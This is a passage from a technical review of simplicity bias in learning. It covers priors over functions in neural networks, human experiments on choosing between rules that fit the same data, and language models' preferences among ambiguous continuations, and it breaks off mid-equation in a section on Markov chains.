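With this weakening, the network mostly produced complex functions at σ_w = 8, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The reason is that the number of functions grows with complexity K roughly as 2^K. At σ_w = 1, the probability of each function fell at about the same rate, as 2^(−K), so the two effects cancelled and the network was about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. If the probability instead fell as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability for each level of complexity would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million times as likely as those of complexity 20.

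Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks that started with σ_w = 1 generalized well, and those that started with σ_w = 8 did significantly worse. All the learners did badly on very complex targets.

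Over 1,000 runs for each of three targets, the function that the σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target. So the strong simplicity bias that helps with simple targets also tends to make the network learn a rule simpler than the true one when such a rule fits the data.

The prior also predicted the results of training quite well. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this by the prior for each level of complexity to predict how complex the learned functions would be, and the predictions matched the main trends across targets and training-set sizes. In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit beyond the target's complexity, the random learner's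 error grew steadily, while the σ_w = 1 network's error barely changed. The network could express the complex functions but seldom found them, so removing them made little difference.

Larger σ_w also raised the error of tanh networks on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). When the experimenters made the target more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels, the networks more biased toward simple functions lost some of their advantage. These systems are too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so the argument that the same explanation applies relies on the similar pattern of results. In both settings, changing the initial weights alters both how common each function is under random sampling and where training starts. Either change could explain the worse generalization at σ_w = 8.

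### Comparing trained networks with random ones

If the prior largely determines what training finds, training should find each function about as often as that function appears among random networks that fit the same data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, adjusts the weights at each step using a small random batch of examples.

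Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers to sort handwritten digits into even and odd, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They counted each pattern of answers on the test images as a separate function, so 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) functions were compatible with perfect training accuracy. They trained the network a million times from different starting weights and compared the results with a million samples from the Bayesian distribution P(f | S).

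The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which covered 97.7 per cent of the trained networks' probability and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian probability. The two estimates for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although these functions were many orders of magnitude more probable than the average function. The mean error was 1.88 per cent for the trained networks and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian samples. Agreement was similar with other optimisers and architectures, and on clothing images, film reviews and a small radar dataset, though it was looser in some cases.

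Nobody could draw random networks until one classified 10,000 images correctly, so Mingard and colleagues calculated the effect of the training data instead. They could do this because the outputs of an extremely wide random network follow a joint normal distribution, called a Gaussian process. For some loss functions they needed a further approximation. They acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled networks of finite width by a different method, found larger differences between Bayesian and trained networks.

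The result is strong evidence about the role of the prior on ordinary test data, but it supports a narrower claim than "training samples from the prior." Errors on different images were roughly independent, so multiplying the probabilities for single images gives an estimate of the probability of a whole pattern of answers. Much of the agreement between the two methods therefore comes from the same images being hard for both. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so this was not a separating test. Training and sampling could match on ordinary digits and still give different answers on a separating test.

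### Untrained language models

Goldblum and colleagues looked for a similar prior in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave it random weights, generated a sequence of ten symbols from a two-symbol alphabet, and repeated this a million times with fresh weights. They measured complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Low-complexity sequences were exponentially more probable. The untrained models could also predict the next symbol better than chance when the sequence was repetitive enough. Pretrained models had a stronger bias toward repetition.

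On sequences of 100 symbols, the average complexities show how much training added:

| Source of sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, random weights (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2 pretrained, base | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 pretrained, medium | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 pretrained, large | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences per row, the difference between untrained models and uniform randomness is statistically beyond doubt, but it is only about 0.4 of a symbol. Pretraining lowered the average by another 37 to 52 symbols, so on this measure most of a trained GPT-2's preference for repetition comes from the text it learned from. The average understates how unusual the untrained models are, though. One sequence in 270 made up of a single repeated symbol would be enough to produce the 0.4-symbol gap, and uniform sampling would essentially never generate such a sequence.

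### More room in weight space, or faster learning

There are two main explanations of why trained networks end up with simple functions. According to the volume explanation, simple functions occupy more of weight space, so almost any method of finding weights that fit the data tends to find one. According to the speed explanation, gradient descent learns simple features first, and once they fit the data there is little pressure to learn anything else. Researchers call this lack of pressure *gradient starvation*.

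The starvation comes from the shape of the loss. A common loss for a two-class example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m measures how strongly the network favours the correct class. The example changes the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to about 0.007 at m = 5. Once one feature has raised the margin to 5, the example changes every weight about 75 times less than at m = 0, including those that could have learned a second feature.

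In a linear classifier with two features that always agree in training, A with size 1 and B with size 0.1, gradient descent from zero raises A's weight ten times as fast as B's, so A's contribution to the margin grows a hundred times as fast. When the margin reaches 5, B contributes only 0.05. When the features disagree at test time, the classifier follows A every time. Random sampling gives nearly the same result: if both weights are drawn from the same normal distribution and only the draws that fit the training data are kept, 94 per cent of them follow A. Measuring only which feature the classifier follows therefore can't distinguish an explanation based on gradient descent from one based on random sampling here.

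The volume and speed explanations make different predictions about the effects of changing how a network is trained. If volume determines which rule is learned, the choice of optimiser, the order of the examples and the length of training should change the rule only slightly, and sampling random weights should predict it. If speed determines it, slowing down the learning of the simple feature or stopping training at a different time should change which rule the network follows.

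The comparison of trained and sampled networks supports volume as the explanation, since changing the optimiser made only small differences. Networks are also biased before training, when speed of learning can't play any part. Goldblum and colleagues cite research in which networks generalised well after training on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness of SGD, or without any gradients. Speed of learning can't explain the result without gradients. The details of the training method do matter somewhat, though. Mingard and colleagues found that an idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, missed functions that accounted for about a third of the probability under SGD.

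Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, directly measured how fast a network learns different labelings of four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle). Each object receives a two-bit label, which allows 256 labelings. In eight of these, one bit stands for colour and the other for shape. Another sixteen give every object its own label but follow no such system. Ren trained the same network from the same starting weights on each labeling and compared learning speed with the length of the labeling's grammar-based description. Labelings with shorter descriptions were faster to learn. In the twelve settings that used plain layered networks, the correlation between description length and learning time was between 0.44 and 0.69.

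Ren explains this by how learning one example changes the network's output on another. Learning that a blue box is 00 also makes the network more likely to give a blue circle 0 as its first bit. This helps if the first bit stands for colour, but in an unsystematic labeling, later training may have to undo it.

The pattern did not hold for every network. In a ResNet, an architecture designed for images, the correlation was 0.67 in one setting with SGD and absent in another. With the optimiser Adam it reversed, to −0.51 and −0.29, so labelings with longer descriptions tended to be faster to learn. The experiment also doesn't test which of several rules a network learns, because the four examples cover all four objects and determine the labeling completely. Simple labelings were often faster to learn, but the experiment doesn't show that networks prefer them for that reason. One could test this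 by training the ResNet with both optimisers on data that fit both a simple and a complex rule, and checking whether the preferred rule changes with the learning speeds.

Both explanations may be partly right. Mingard and colleagues regard the prior as the main influence and the optimiser as secondary, but their 2025 study suggests that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably came from the optimiser's biases. If so, results on small classifiers may overstate the prior's influence in the systems people now use.

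### Changing the units changes the preference

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, treated the simplicity bias as something a designer can adjust. An inner loop trained a new network with a given *activation function*, the non-linear operation that each unit applies, and an outer loop adjusted that function to maximise accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the resulting functions improved accuracy very little over ReLU. When the search began from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that was already widely used.

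On other tasks, ReLU was clearly worse than learned activation functions. When the networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned activation functions improved accuracy, and the networks computed more complex functions. Across 16 tabular datasets, they let neural networks match decision trees, which usually do better on such data. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU was already fairly good for some.

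One experiment tested which of two rules networks learn. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, they scored no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Tuning the activation function for either half shifted the networks towards that half. However, the tuning used images in which only that half was informative, so it in effect supplied the missing information about which rule the experimenters wanted.

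The shift was also incomplete. If training went on long enough, the networks came to rely mainly on the digit again. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of gradient starvation, in which the first feature learned prevents the network from learning the others. It also shows that when training stops can affect which rule the network learns, which the volume explanation alone would not predict.

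For the tabular data, Teney and colleagues found evidence for the volume explanation. They randomly changed the weights of trained networks and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. The functions around the most accurate network were much more complex than those around the ReLU network. Changing the activation function had made complex functions more common in that part of weight space.

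### The studies measure different kinds of simplicity

Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, each study uses a substitute:

| Measure | Where it was used | What counts as complex |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | Boolean functions | Few stretches of the output string repeat earlier ones |
| Critical sample ratio | Image classifiers | Many images lie close to a point with a different label |
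| Block length | GPT-2 sequences | Only a long block produces the sequence by repetition |
| Grammar coding length | Labelings of four objects | The labeling needs many separate rules |
| Total variation | Networks with learned activation functions | The output rises and falls a lot between two training examples |

In the Boolean experiments, replacing Lempel-Ziv complexity with other measures gave similar results, which suggests that the broad trend doesn't depend on the exact measure. But the measures can disagree sharply about a particular rule. The sequence 0000000001 has the maximum block length of 10, the same as a patternless sequence, though it would be very simple by a Lempel-Ziv measure. Parity has a very short program, but it would be maximally complex by a measure based on nearby points with different labels, because changing any single input changes its output.

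Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, can also be written in one short line of code, but its total variation is high because its output keeps jumping back to zero. In Teney and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks either learned such rules long after memorising the training examples or never learned them. Wave-shaped activation functions made learning addition modulo 27 about ten times as fast. They conclude that ReLU networks prefer simplicity too strongly for this task, which is right if simple means smooth, but if simplicity is measured by program length, the preference was too weak. Ranking the candidate rules by program length would have led someone to expect the networks to learn modular addition early, whereas ranking them by total variation would have predicted the delay.

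## Experiments on people who continue sequences and choose between rules

People also have to choose among rules that fit what they have seen, and psychologists have studied these choices since the 1960s. As with networks, which rule is simplest depends on the measure of simplicity.

In 1963, Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky studied how people continue letter series such as c, a, d, a, e, a, f, a. They described these series with a few operations, such as "same letter", "next letter of the alphabet" and going round in a cycle (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021, *A theory of memory for binary sequences*). In this example, the series alternates between a letter that moves one step along the alphabet and the letter a, so the next letter is g.

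In the 1990s, Joshua Tenenbaum introduced the number game, in which a person sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 from a hidden category and judges which other numbers belong to it. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two", and people strongly favour powers of two. Tenenbaum's explanation is that the examples are more probable under that rule. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only seven powers of two, counting 1. If someone draws four examples at random from the category, the probability of getting these four is (1/50)⁴ under the first rule and (1/7)⁴ under the second, which is about 2,600 times as high. Both rules cover every example, but powers of two fits better in the Bayesian sense, so the explanation doesn't need a preference for simplicity. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the category "2, 8, 16 and 64 only" would make the examples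 more probable still, and something else must make people disregard it.

One possible explanation for how people choose between rules is that they prefer short descriptions. Nick Chater proposed in the 1990s that the mind looks for the simplest description of what it encounters, and he and Paul Vitányi later argued that this preference appears throughout cognition, from perception to language learning.

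### Regularities that people notice

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *Probability, algorithmic complexity, and subjective randomness*, objected that people don't notice everything a short program can produce. The sequence TTHTTTHHTH looks like ten coin tosses, but it comes from the digits of pi, rounded to 3.141592654 as on a pocket calculator, with T for each odd digit and H for each even one. A short program could continue the sequence indefinitely. They concluded that the structures people find simple are only some of those that are easy to express in a program.

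They therefore treated a judgment of randomness as a comparison between two possible sources of a sequence X:

randomness of X = log₂ [P(X | random source) / P(X | regular source)].

For n tosses of a fair coin, the first probability is 2⁻ⁿ. If the second is 2^(−K(X)), the formula gives K(X) − n, so a sequence seems random when no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. The second probability can also come from a much more limited device that produces only the regularities people notice.

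To identify those regularities, they asked 20 students to classify 128 sequences of eight tosses as random or regular. A model that recognised only repeated short patterns, such as HHHH or HTHT, made predictions that correlated 0.69 with the students' judgments. Adding mirror symmetry raised the correlation to 0.79, and adding exact duplication of the first half raised it to 0.83. They fitted the model to these same judgments, but each addition improved the fit by far more than an extra adjustable number would by chance.

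An experiment by two economists compared many measures of this kind on the same people and found large differences among the measures. Simon had argued in 1972 that the choice among them hardly matters, because they all correlate strongly.

### Learning small machines from twelve examples

Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, showed people the behaviour of very small machines known as *finite automata*. Such a machine has a fixed number of states, each with an output letter, x or y. At every step it receives an input letter, a or b, and moves to a state that depends on the input and its current state. The experiment used four two-state machines and four three-state extensions of them.

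The participants completed eight tasks online, one for each machine. In each task they first saw twelve inputs with their outputs. They then saw twelve more inputs, one at a time, and predicted each output without learning whether they were right. Finally they described the rule in words for a future participant. They could earn money for correct predictions and for a description that helped that participant.

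Kendall and Oprea counted a person as having *extracted* a rule if at least 11 of their 12 predictions agreed with it. Someone guessing would match a given rule this closely about 0.3 per cent of the time. In the first treatment, "Unique", 99 people saw data that only one machine with fewer than four states could have produced. Larger machines can always fit the data too, but the participants' descriptions gave no sign that anyone had come up with one that worked.

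| What the machine does | States | Patterns needed | People who extracted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates x and y whatever the input | 2 | 2 | 76% |
| Repeats x, y, x whatever the input | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Gives x after a and y after b | 2 | 2 | 64% |
| Gives x after a; b switches the output | 2 | 3 | 35% |
| b steps through the cycle x, x, y; a returns to its start | 3 | 5 | 29% |
| Gives y after two or more b's in a row, otherwise x | 3 | 3 | 22% |
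| b switches the output; a leaves it unchanged | 2 | 4 | 22% |
| b steps through a three-part cycle; a leaves the output unchanged | 3 | No finite number | 5% |

On average, people found a working rule 41 per cent of the time. Those who succeeded on the hard machines usually succeeded on the easy ones too, which suggests that the machines have a similar order of difficulty for different people.

The number of states explains little of that order. Success rates for two-state machines ranged from 22 to 76 per cent, and the two machines that ignore their input were almost equally easy, although one has two states and the other three. The best predictors were two measures of how much information a person must process to use the rule. *Partition complexity*, the third column of the table, is the smallest number of patterns that cover every case. Copying the input takes two patterns ("after a,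 x" and "after b, y"). The switching machine takes four, because a person must combine each input with each possible previous output. *Sparsity complexity* is the number of earlier letters a person must look at, which is one for copying and two for switching. Both measures had rank correlations with success of at least two thirds. Partition complexity doesn't predict the order perfectly, since the machine that needs five patterns was slightly easier than two that need fewer.

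The switching machine computes parity. If its output starts at x, the output is y whenever the number of b's so far is odd. Four out of five people failed to learn it from twelve examples, even though its program is short.

Kolmogorov complexity predicted success poorly, but Kendall and Oprea tested it only in a limited form. They approximated it with Lempel-Ziv complexity and a related measure, applied separately to the string of inputs and the string of outputs. This measures how irregular each string is, whereas the length of the rule is the length of a program that turns the inputs into the outputs. Kendall and Oprea note that program length would be more promising, but they knew of no way to approximate it. The result therefore shows that people's difficulty did not come from irregular-looking strings, but it doesn't rule out every measure based on the length of the rule. The number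 of transitions in the machine's diagram, which is closer to such a length, predicted success somewhat better.

Many people could follow a rule they couldn't state. They gave correct descriptions only 65 per cent as often as they made successful predictions. One participant who had just predicted the outputs of a three-state machine told the future reader, "I'm sorry, you're on your own with this one." Asking people which rule they used would have missed much of what they had learned, which is a good reason to rely on their predictions for new cases.

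### When several machines fit

In the second treatment, "Multiple", another 101 people saw data from the same eight machines, but this time between 2 and 20 small machines fitted each data set. The twelve predictions served as the separating test. In the *Supplement to "On the complexity of forming mental models"* (2024), Kendall and Oprea print the data for the copying task:

| | Letters |
|---|---|
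| Inputs | b a b a b b b b b b b a |
| Outputs | y x y x y y y y y y y x |

The outputs fit a rule that copies the inputs, with y for b and x for a. They also fit the rule "b gives y, and a switches the output". Every a in the data comes right after an output of y, so switching gives x, as copying does. The next input in the experiment was another a, for which copying gives x and switching gives y. The two rules give different outputs for four of the twelve test inputs.

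Copying needs two patterns, one fewer than the rival rule. In this task, 84 per cent of people found a rule that fitted the data, and 69 per cent of all people found copying. So about four in five of those who found a rule chose copying, although 20 small machines fitted the data.

For all eight tasks, Kendall and Oprea used a statistical model to estimate which rule each person was following. The estimate clearly identified a single rule in 58 per cent of cases. In more than two thirds of these, it was the simplest available rule by partition or sparsity complexity, compared with less than a third expected if people had chosen at random among the fitting rules. People also chose the simplest rule more often than chance under the other measures, but less often than under these two. The comparison excluded the approximations to Kolmogorov complexity because they measure the complexity of data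 sets and so cannot distinguish between rules that fit the same data.

The two-thirds figure leaves out the 42 per cent of cases in which no single rule stood out. Some of those people were probably guessing, and others may have mixed rules or changed their minds. We can infer only that people who follow a clear rule tend to follow a simple one, not that two thirds of all people who see ambiguous data will follow the simplest rule.

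The result also doesn't show that people considered several rules and preferred the simplest. Someone who noticed early on that the outputs copied the inputs may have stopped looking. Kendall and Oprea allow for this when they say that people are attracted to simple rules "or good at discovering" them. They found no significant relation between the number of available rules and how much the ambiguous data improved people's success. A random search should do better when there are more rules to find, so they infer that people look for some rules before others. But with only eight tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

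People were also sometimes less likely to extract the rule that had produced the data when the data was ambiguous. For the two-state machine in which a gives x and b switches the output, 35 per cent extracted the rule when it was the only small one that fitted. With ambiguous data, 33 per cent extracted some fitting rule, but only 21 per cent extracted that one. Choosing another fitting rule wasn't an error, since people couldn't tell from the twelve examples which rule had produced them.

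Karthik Durvasula and Adam Liter (2020) found a similar preference in people learning artificial languages. In *There is a simplicity bias when generalising from ambiguous data*, they taught people made-up words whose sound patterns fitted several generalizations of different complexity. Over three experiments, the learners could keep track of more than one generalization about the same sounds, but they learned only the simplest ones consistent with the words. People can therefore prefer simple rules and still learn more than one.

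### A small mental language

Counting patterns works for machines that react to their inputs, but many sequences have patterns nested inside larger ones. Planton and colleagues proposed that people store such sequences as short programs in a "language of thought". For sequences of two items, A and B, the language has a few instructions: stay on the same item, change to the other one, and repeat an instruction or group of instructions a set number of times, possibly with a change between repetitions. Each basic instruction adds a fixed amount to the program's length, and a repetition adds the number of digits in its repeat count. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

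Repeating a pattern adds little to its description in this language, so a sequence's length has little effect on its complexity. AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB have the same complexity because both take two instructions and two digits. The second would score much higher on a measure that adds up all the changes within a sequence.

The experimenters played each sequence repeatedly and asked people to respond when one of its items was wrong. For ten sequences of 16 sounds, average performance, combining speed and accuracy, correlated 0.98 with predicted complexity. People's ratings of the sequences' complexity correlated 0.94 with the prediction. Twelve sequences of 12 sounds gave lower correlations of about 0.6. A further experiment found a similar effect with both sounds and images, so the effect can't be due only to how people hear rhythm.

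Complexity affected performance more when people had to remember longer sequences. After allowing for how unexpected each wrong item was, a one-unit increase in complexity worsened the combined performance score by 52 milliseconds for sequences of 16 items, 24 for 12 and 11 for 8. For 6 items the effect was only 1 millisecond and indistinguishable from zero. People can remember about that many items without compressing them, so a shorter description helps them little. For short sequences, how often one item followed another predicted performance better than complexity did.

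Planton and colleagues also compared their measure with six others on the pooled data from the experiments with sounds, which covered 113 people and 88 sequences. The six included Lempel-Ziv complexity and an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity based on how often small, randomly chosen computer programs output a given sequence. The measure based on the mental language predicted performance better than all six, and an amended version did better still. In the original language, the least complex program for ABBAAB divides it into AB, BA and AB and has a complexity of 5. But this splits BB and AA, which people hear as groups. The amended version requires programs to keep such groups whole, which raises the complexity to 9. A short program therefore doesn't seem to help people if it splits the groups they first hear.

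These experiments tested memory. Each person heard the whole sequence many times and didn't have to choose between rival continuations. The results are good evidence about the code people use to remember sequences, but they support a prediction about rule choice only if people use the same code when they generalize.

### How experience changes the language

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, tested memory and continuation together and allowed the mental language to grow. They recruited 100 people online and analysed data from 96. Each person worked with five melodies, divided into segments of about 15 notes and limited to six different pitches. Participants learned each segment by pressing the key for each note, then played it from memory. After five segments, they improvised a sixth that they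 had never heard.

In the model that Zhou and colleagues propose, people store a melody as a series of small programs such as "climb from D" or "repeat B four times". Someone who hears D, E, F, B might first store "climb from D", which produces D, E, F, G and gets the last note wrong. If more B's follow, they can revise this to a short climb followed by a repeated B. The model limits how many candidate programs a person considers and how far back they can revise. It also trades accuracy against length, so a person may keep a short program that gets a few notes wrong.

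Programs that have been useful go into two libraries, one for the current melody and one for all melodies so far. The weight of a program π when the learner considers what comes next is approximately

n_local(π) + α_local × n_global(π) + α_local × α_global × H(π),

where the n's count how often each library has recorded the program, H(π) is its probability in the starting language, and the α's are adjustable numbers.

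A few uses can reverse an initial preference. Suppose both α's are 1, and program A starts with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and program B with 2⁻¹⁰. Before any experience, B is favoured by about 1,000 to one. If A then has a count of seven in the global library and B has never been used, A is favoured by about 7,000 to one. The choice of language can determine which of two short rules is preferred, and here the learner's history determines the language. Goodman gave a similar answer to his riddle about emeralds. He thought "green" should be preferred to "grue" because people have used it in many more successful predictions.

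People made errors on 46 per cent of notes when they played from memory, compared with 83 per cent for guessing and 64 per cent for a model that predicts each note only from the one before. Their errors tended to make the melody more regular. Zhou and colleagues counted an error as a simplification if small programs could compress the notes a person played more than they could compress the correct notes. Simplifications were about five times as common as the next most common type of error, repeating earlier material. The researchers fixed the set of small programs beforehand and used the same set for every model they compared, but they had chosen its operations, such as climbing, repeating and reversing.

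The model with two libraries was the best account of the recall data for 53 of the 96 people, well ahead of any other model. Of the remaining 43, a model with one library was best for 21, one with a fixed grammar for 17, and models that stored only repeated notes or copied fragments for 5.

The improvised endings are the harder test, because no single continuation is correct and the models had been fitted only to recall. Zhou and colleagues scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what a person played, so lower is better. The two-library model scored 6.93, the model based on single-note transitions 14.21, and guessing 25.69. If guessing means giving each of the six pitches an equal chance, these scores correspond to average probabilities per note of about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.17. The two-library model was much worse at predicting who would do well, as its predicted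 error rates for the improvised segment correlated only 0.23 with the actual rates across people.

The experiment supports the idea that people reuse what they have learned, but it doesn't directly test the effect of order, because Zhou and colleagues did not vary which structures people encountered first. They leave that experiment for future work.

### The order of the examples

An ideal Bayesian learner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the examples come in, because its final weights are a product of the prior and one factor for each example, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. People do not behave this way. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, model an earlier version of the number game in which Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman showed people the same seven numbers in two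 orders:

- 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
- 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39

People who saw 31 early tended to infer a category such as "numbers around 30" and kept to it as they saw more multiples of three. Those who saw 31 late had already settled on multiples of three and tended to disregard it. Six of the seven numbers are multiples of three, so either group could have concluded that 31 was a mistake, but mainly the second group did.

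This anchoring grew stronger when people also had to memorise three unrelated numbers, which suggests that limited mental resources cause it or at least contribute to it. A person who can keep only a few candidate rules in mind will drop some early, and may not return to them when later examples favour them.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a model that works in this way, using the language model GPT-4 to propose candidate rules in English and translate them into code. The model checks the code against the examples, gives more weight to rules that take fewer words, and revises its small set of candidates after each new example. The model reproduced both order effects, and reducing the set from 70 candidates to 20 reproduced the effect of distraction.

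In another test, people learned 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers. Using only five proposals, the model predicted people's difficulty with the procedures more accurately than an earlier program that searched through 500,000 candidates. In a game where players build arrangements of blocks to work out a hidden rule, the model's match to people first improved with more computation and then got worse. So people's choices resemble the results of a short search more than a thorough one.

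However, a short search succeeds only if good candidates come up early. GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so its first suggestions probably reflect what people find natural. The model shows how much a few well-chosen candidates can explain, but not why those candidates come to mind.

### People and networks on the same task

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, gave people and small neural networks the same classification task. The 87 people learned to sort pictures of bees into good and bad. The bees differed in three features (wing length, body pattern and number of legs), each with two possible values, so there were eight kinds of bee. A rule based on one feature did better than chance but couldn't classify all eight kinds correctly.

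The measure of complexity was *sensitivity*, the number of single-feature changes that would alter a bee's class, averaged over the bees. A rule that uses only wing length has a sensitivity of 1. If a bee is good whenever at least two of its three features are of the good kind, the sensitivity is 1.5. Parity has the maximum sensitivity, 3.

Both people and networks first learned to classify the bees that fit a one-feature rule, and learned the exceptions later. The sensitivity of the rules they followed rose during learning. Each network had one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, and the network results were averaged over 1,000 training runs, so the pattern doesn't depend on one random seed.

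The researchers then hid one feature of each bee and asked people to classify it without feedback. Someone who had learned the full rule might lack the information to apply it. The analysis covered 20 people who had done better than any one-feature rule by the end of training. In their problems, any of the three features could have served as a first approximation. People who had relied more on a feature while learning also relied more on it when another was hidden. An early, simple rule apparently remained available after people had learned a more accurate one.

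This is weaker evidence about rule choice than Kendall and Oprea's experiment, because the simple rule did not fit the training data as well as the full rule, and feedback eventually forced people to go beyond it. Rubruck and colleagues also report no hidden-feature test for the networks. People and networks went through similar stages, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would choose the same rule when both rules fit the data equally well.

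### Choosing the measure before the test

A measure of simplicity predicts people's choices only if researchers fix it before seeing those choices, and several of these studies at least partly meet that condition. Kendall and Oprea tested 14 measures against how well people learned the machines, and the two that did best were also the best at predicting which rule a different group of people chose from ambiguous data. Planton and colleagues took their language from earlier work on how people remember positions around an octagon and simplified it for sequences of two items, but after seeing some of the results they added the requirement to keep groups whole. Zhou and colleagues fitted their libraries to what people recalled, then used them to predict what people improvised.

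So a measure of simplicity must be relative to the person if it is to predict people's choices. A rule is simple for someone if it is short in terms they have already learned, if applying it requires keeping track of only a few things, and if they are likely to find it after a brief search. These conditions usually go together, because a familiar pattern is also easy to think of and to use. But a rule can meet one condition and fail another. For example, few people found the rule "Switch the output after every b", even though it is only six words long.

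No experiment described here completely separates the three conditions, but Kendall and Oprea's copying task could be adapted to do so. One group would first practise the rule "b gives y, and a switches the output" and then see the ambiguous data. A second group would see the same data without practising. Practice doesn't change the number of patterns in either rule, so if that number alone determines the choice, both groups should answer "x" to the next "a" equally often. If learned terms or ease of search also matter, the group that practised should answer "y" more often than the other group.

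## Prompted language models

People's experience affects which rules they find simple. A language model's equivalent of experience is its training, which ends before the user shows it any examples. Researchers call a model's use of the examples in its prompt *in-context learning*. If the model favours one of several rules that fit those examples, the preference must come from its training or from how the prompt presents the examples.

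### Sequences from small formulas

Goldblum and colleagues, who found a slight bias towards repetition in untrained GPT-2 models, also measured how much probability GPT-3 gives to number sequences of different complexity. They generated the sequences from *expression trees*, small formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a tree that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, much as it does under the Solomonoff prior, and this pattern was strongest in the larger versions of GPT-3.

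This result concerns the probability of whole sequences and doesn't show which rule GPT-3 would follow after a few terms that fit two rules. The simple sequences here are also familiar, because ordinary text contains many lists of even numbers and squares. With sentences, models can even favour complexity. *The Density of Thought* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly favour syntactically complex text, and that models trained on equal amounts of simple and complex sentences still gave the complex ones more probability.

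### Number sequences with several continuations

In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models integer sequences that fit more than one rule. The prompt listed eight templates, and each rule was one of these templates with small constants filled in. For example, 1, 2, 3 could come from f(x) = x, which gives 4 next, or from the remainder when x is divided by 4, which gives 0 next.

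The model gave the next number in a sequence in response to one prompt and the rule, written as a line of code, in response to another. The two answers agreed if the rule produced the sequence followed by that number.

| Model | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 15% |

Prompting the models to choose at random among the possible answers hardly changed the agreement. So the models chose fairly consistently among the rules that fit the data, even though they answered the two questions separately.

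Some probability remained on the other valid continuations, though Bartsch and colleagues could check this only for text-davinci-003. They counted a valid alternative if it was more probable than every invalid answer, which was almost always the case. But the probabilities were often tiny, so the model would seldom have produced these alternatives. The median log-probability was about −13.8 for valid answers the model did not give and −20.7 for invalid ones. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to about one in a million and one in a billion.

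Models that write programs also tend to settle on one reading of an incomplete task description. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested them on descriptions that left out necessary details, taking ten programs per task. In one collection, all ten programs behaved identically on 50 to 73 per cent of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. For those tasks, comparing the programs would not have shown a user that the description was ambiguous. Neither study tested whether the preferred reading was the simplest one.

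### Choosing the order of a Markov chain

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on tasks where the simpler explanation is known. A *Markov chain* of order s produces each symbol at random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous s symbols. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain whose probabilities don't depend on the two older symbols, so a sequence from an order-1 chain always fits both descriptions.

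Half of the training sequences came from order-1 chains and half from order-3 chains. Each sequence had its own randomly drawn table of probabilities, so the transformer had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Two natural methods can do this. The order-1 method finds every earlier occurrence of the latest symbol and counts what came next. The order-3 method does the same for the last three symbols together. On new sequences, the transformer's predictions matched the order-1 method when the sequence came from an order-1 chain, and the order-3 method when it came from an order-3 chain.

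Bayes' theorem explains why the lower order should win. The two orders were equally common in training, so the odds between them depend only on the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that each family of chains M gives to the data D when averaged over all its parameter settings θ:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) π(θ) dθ,

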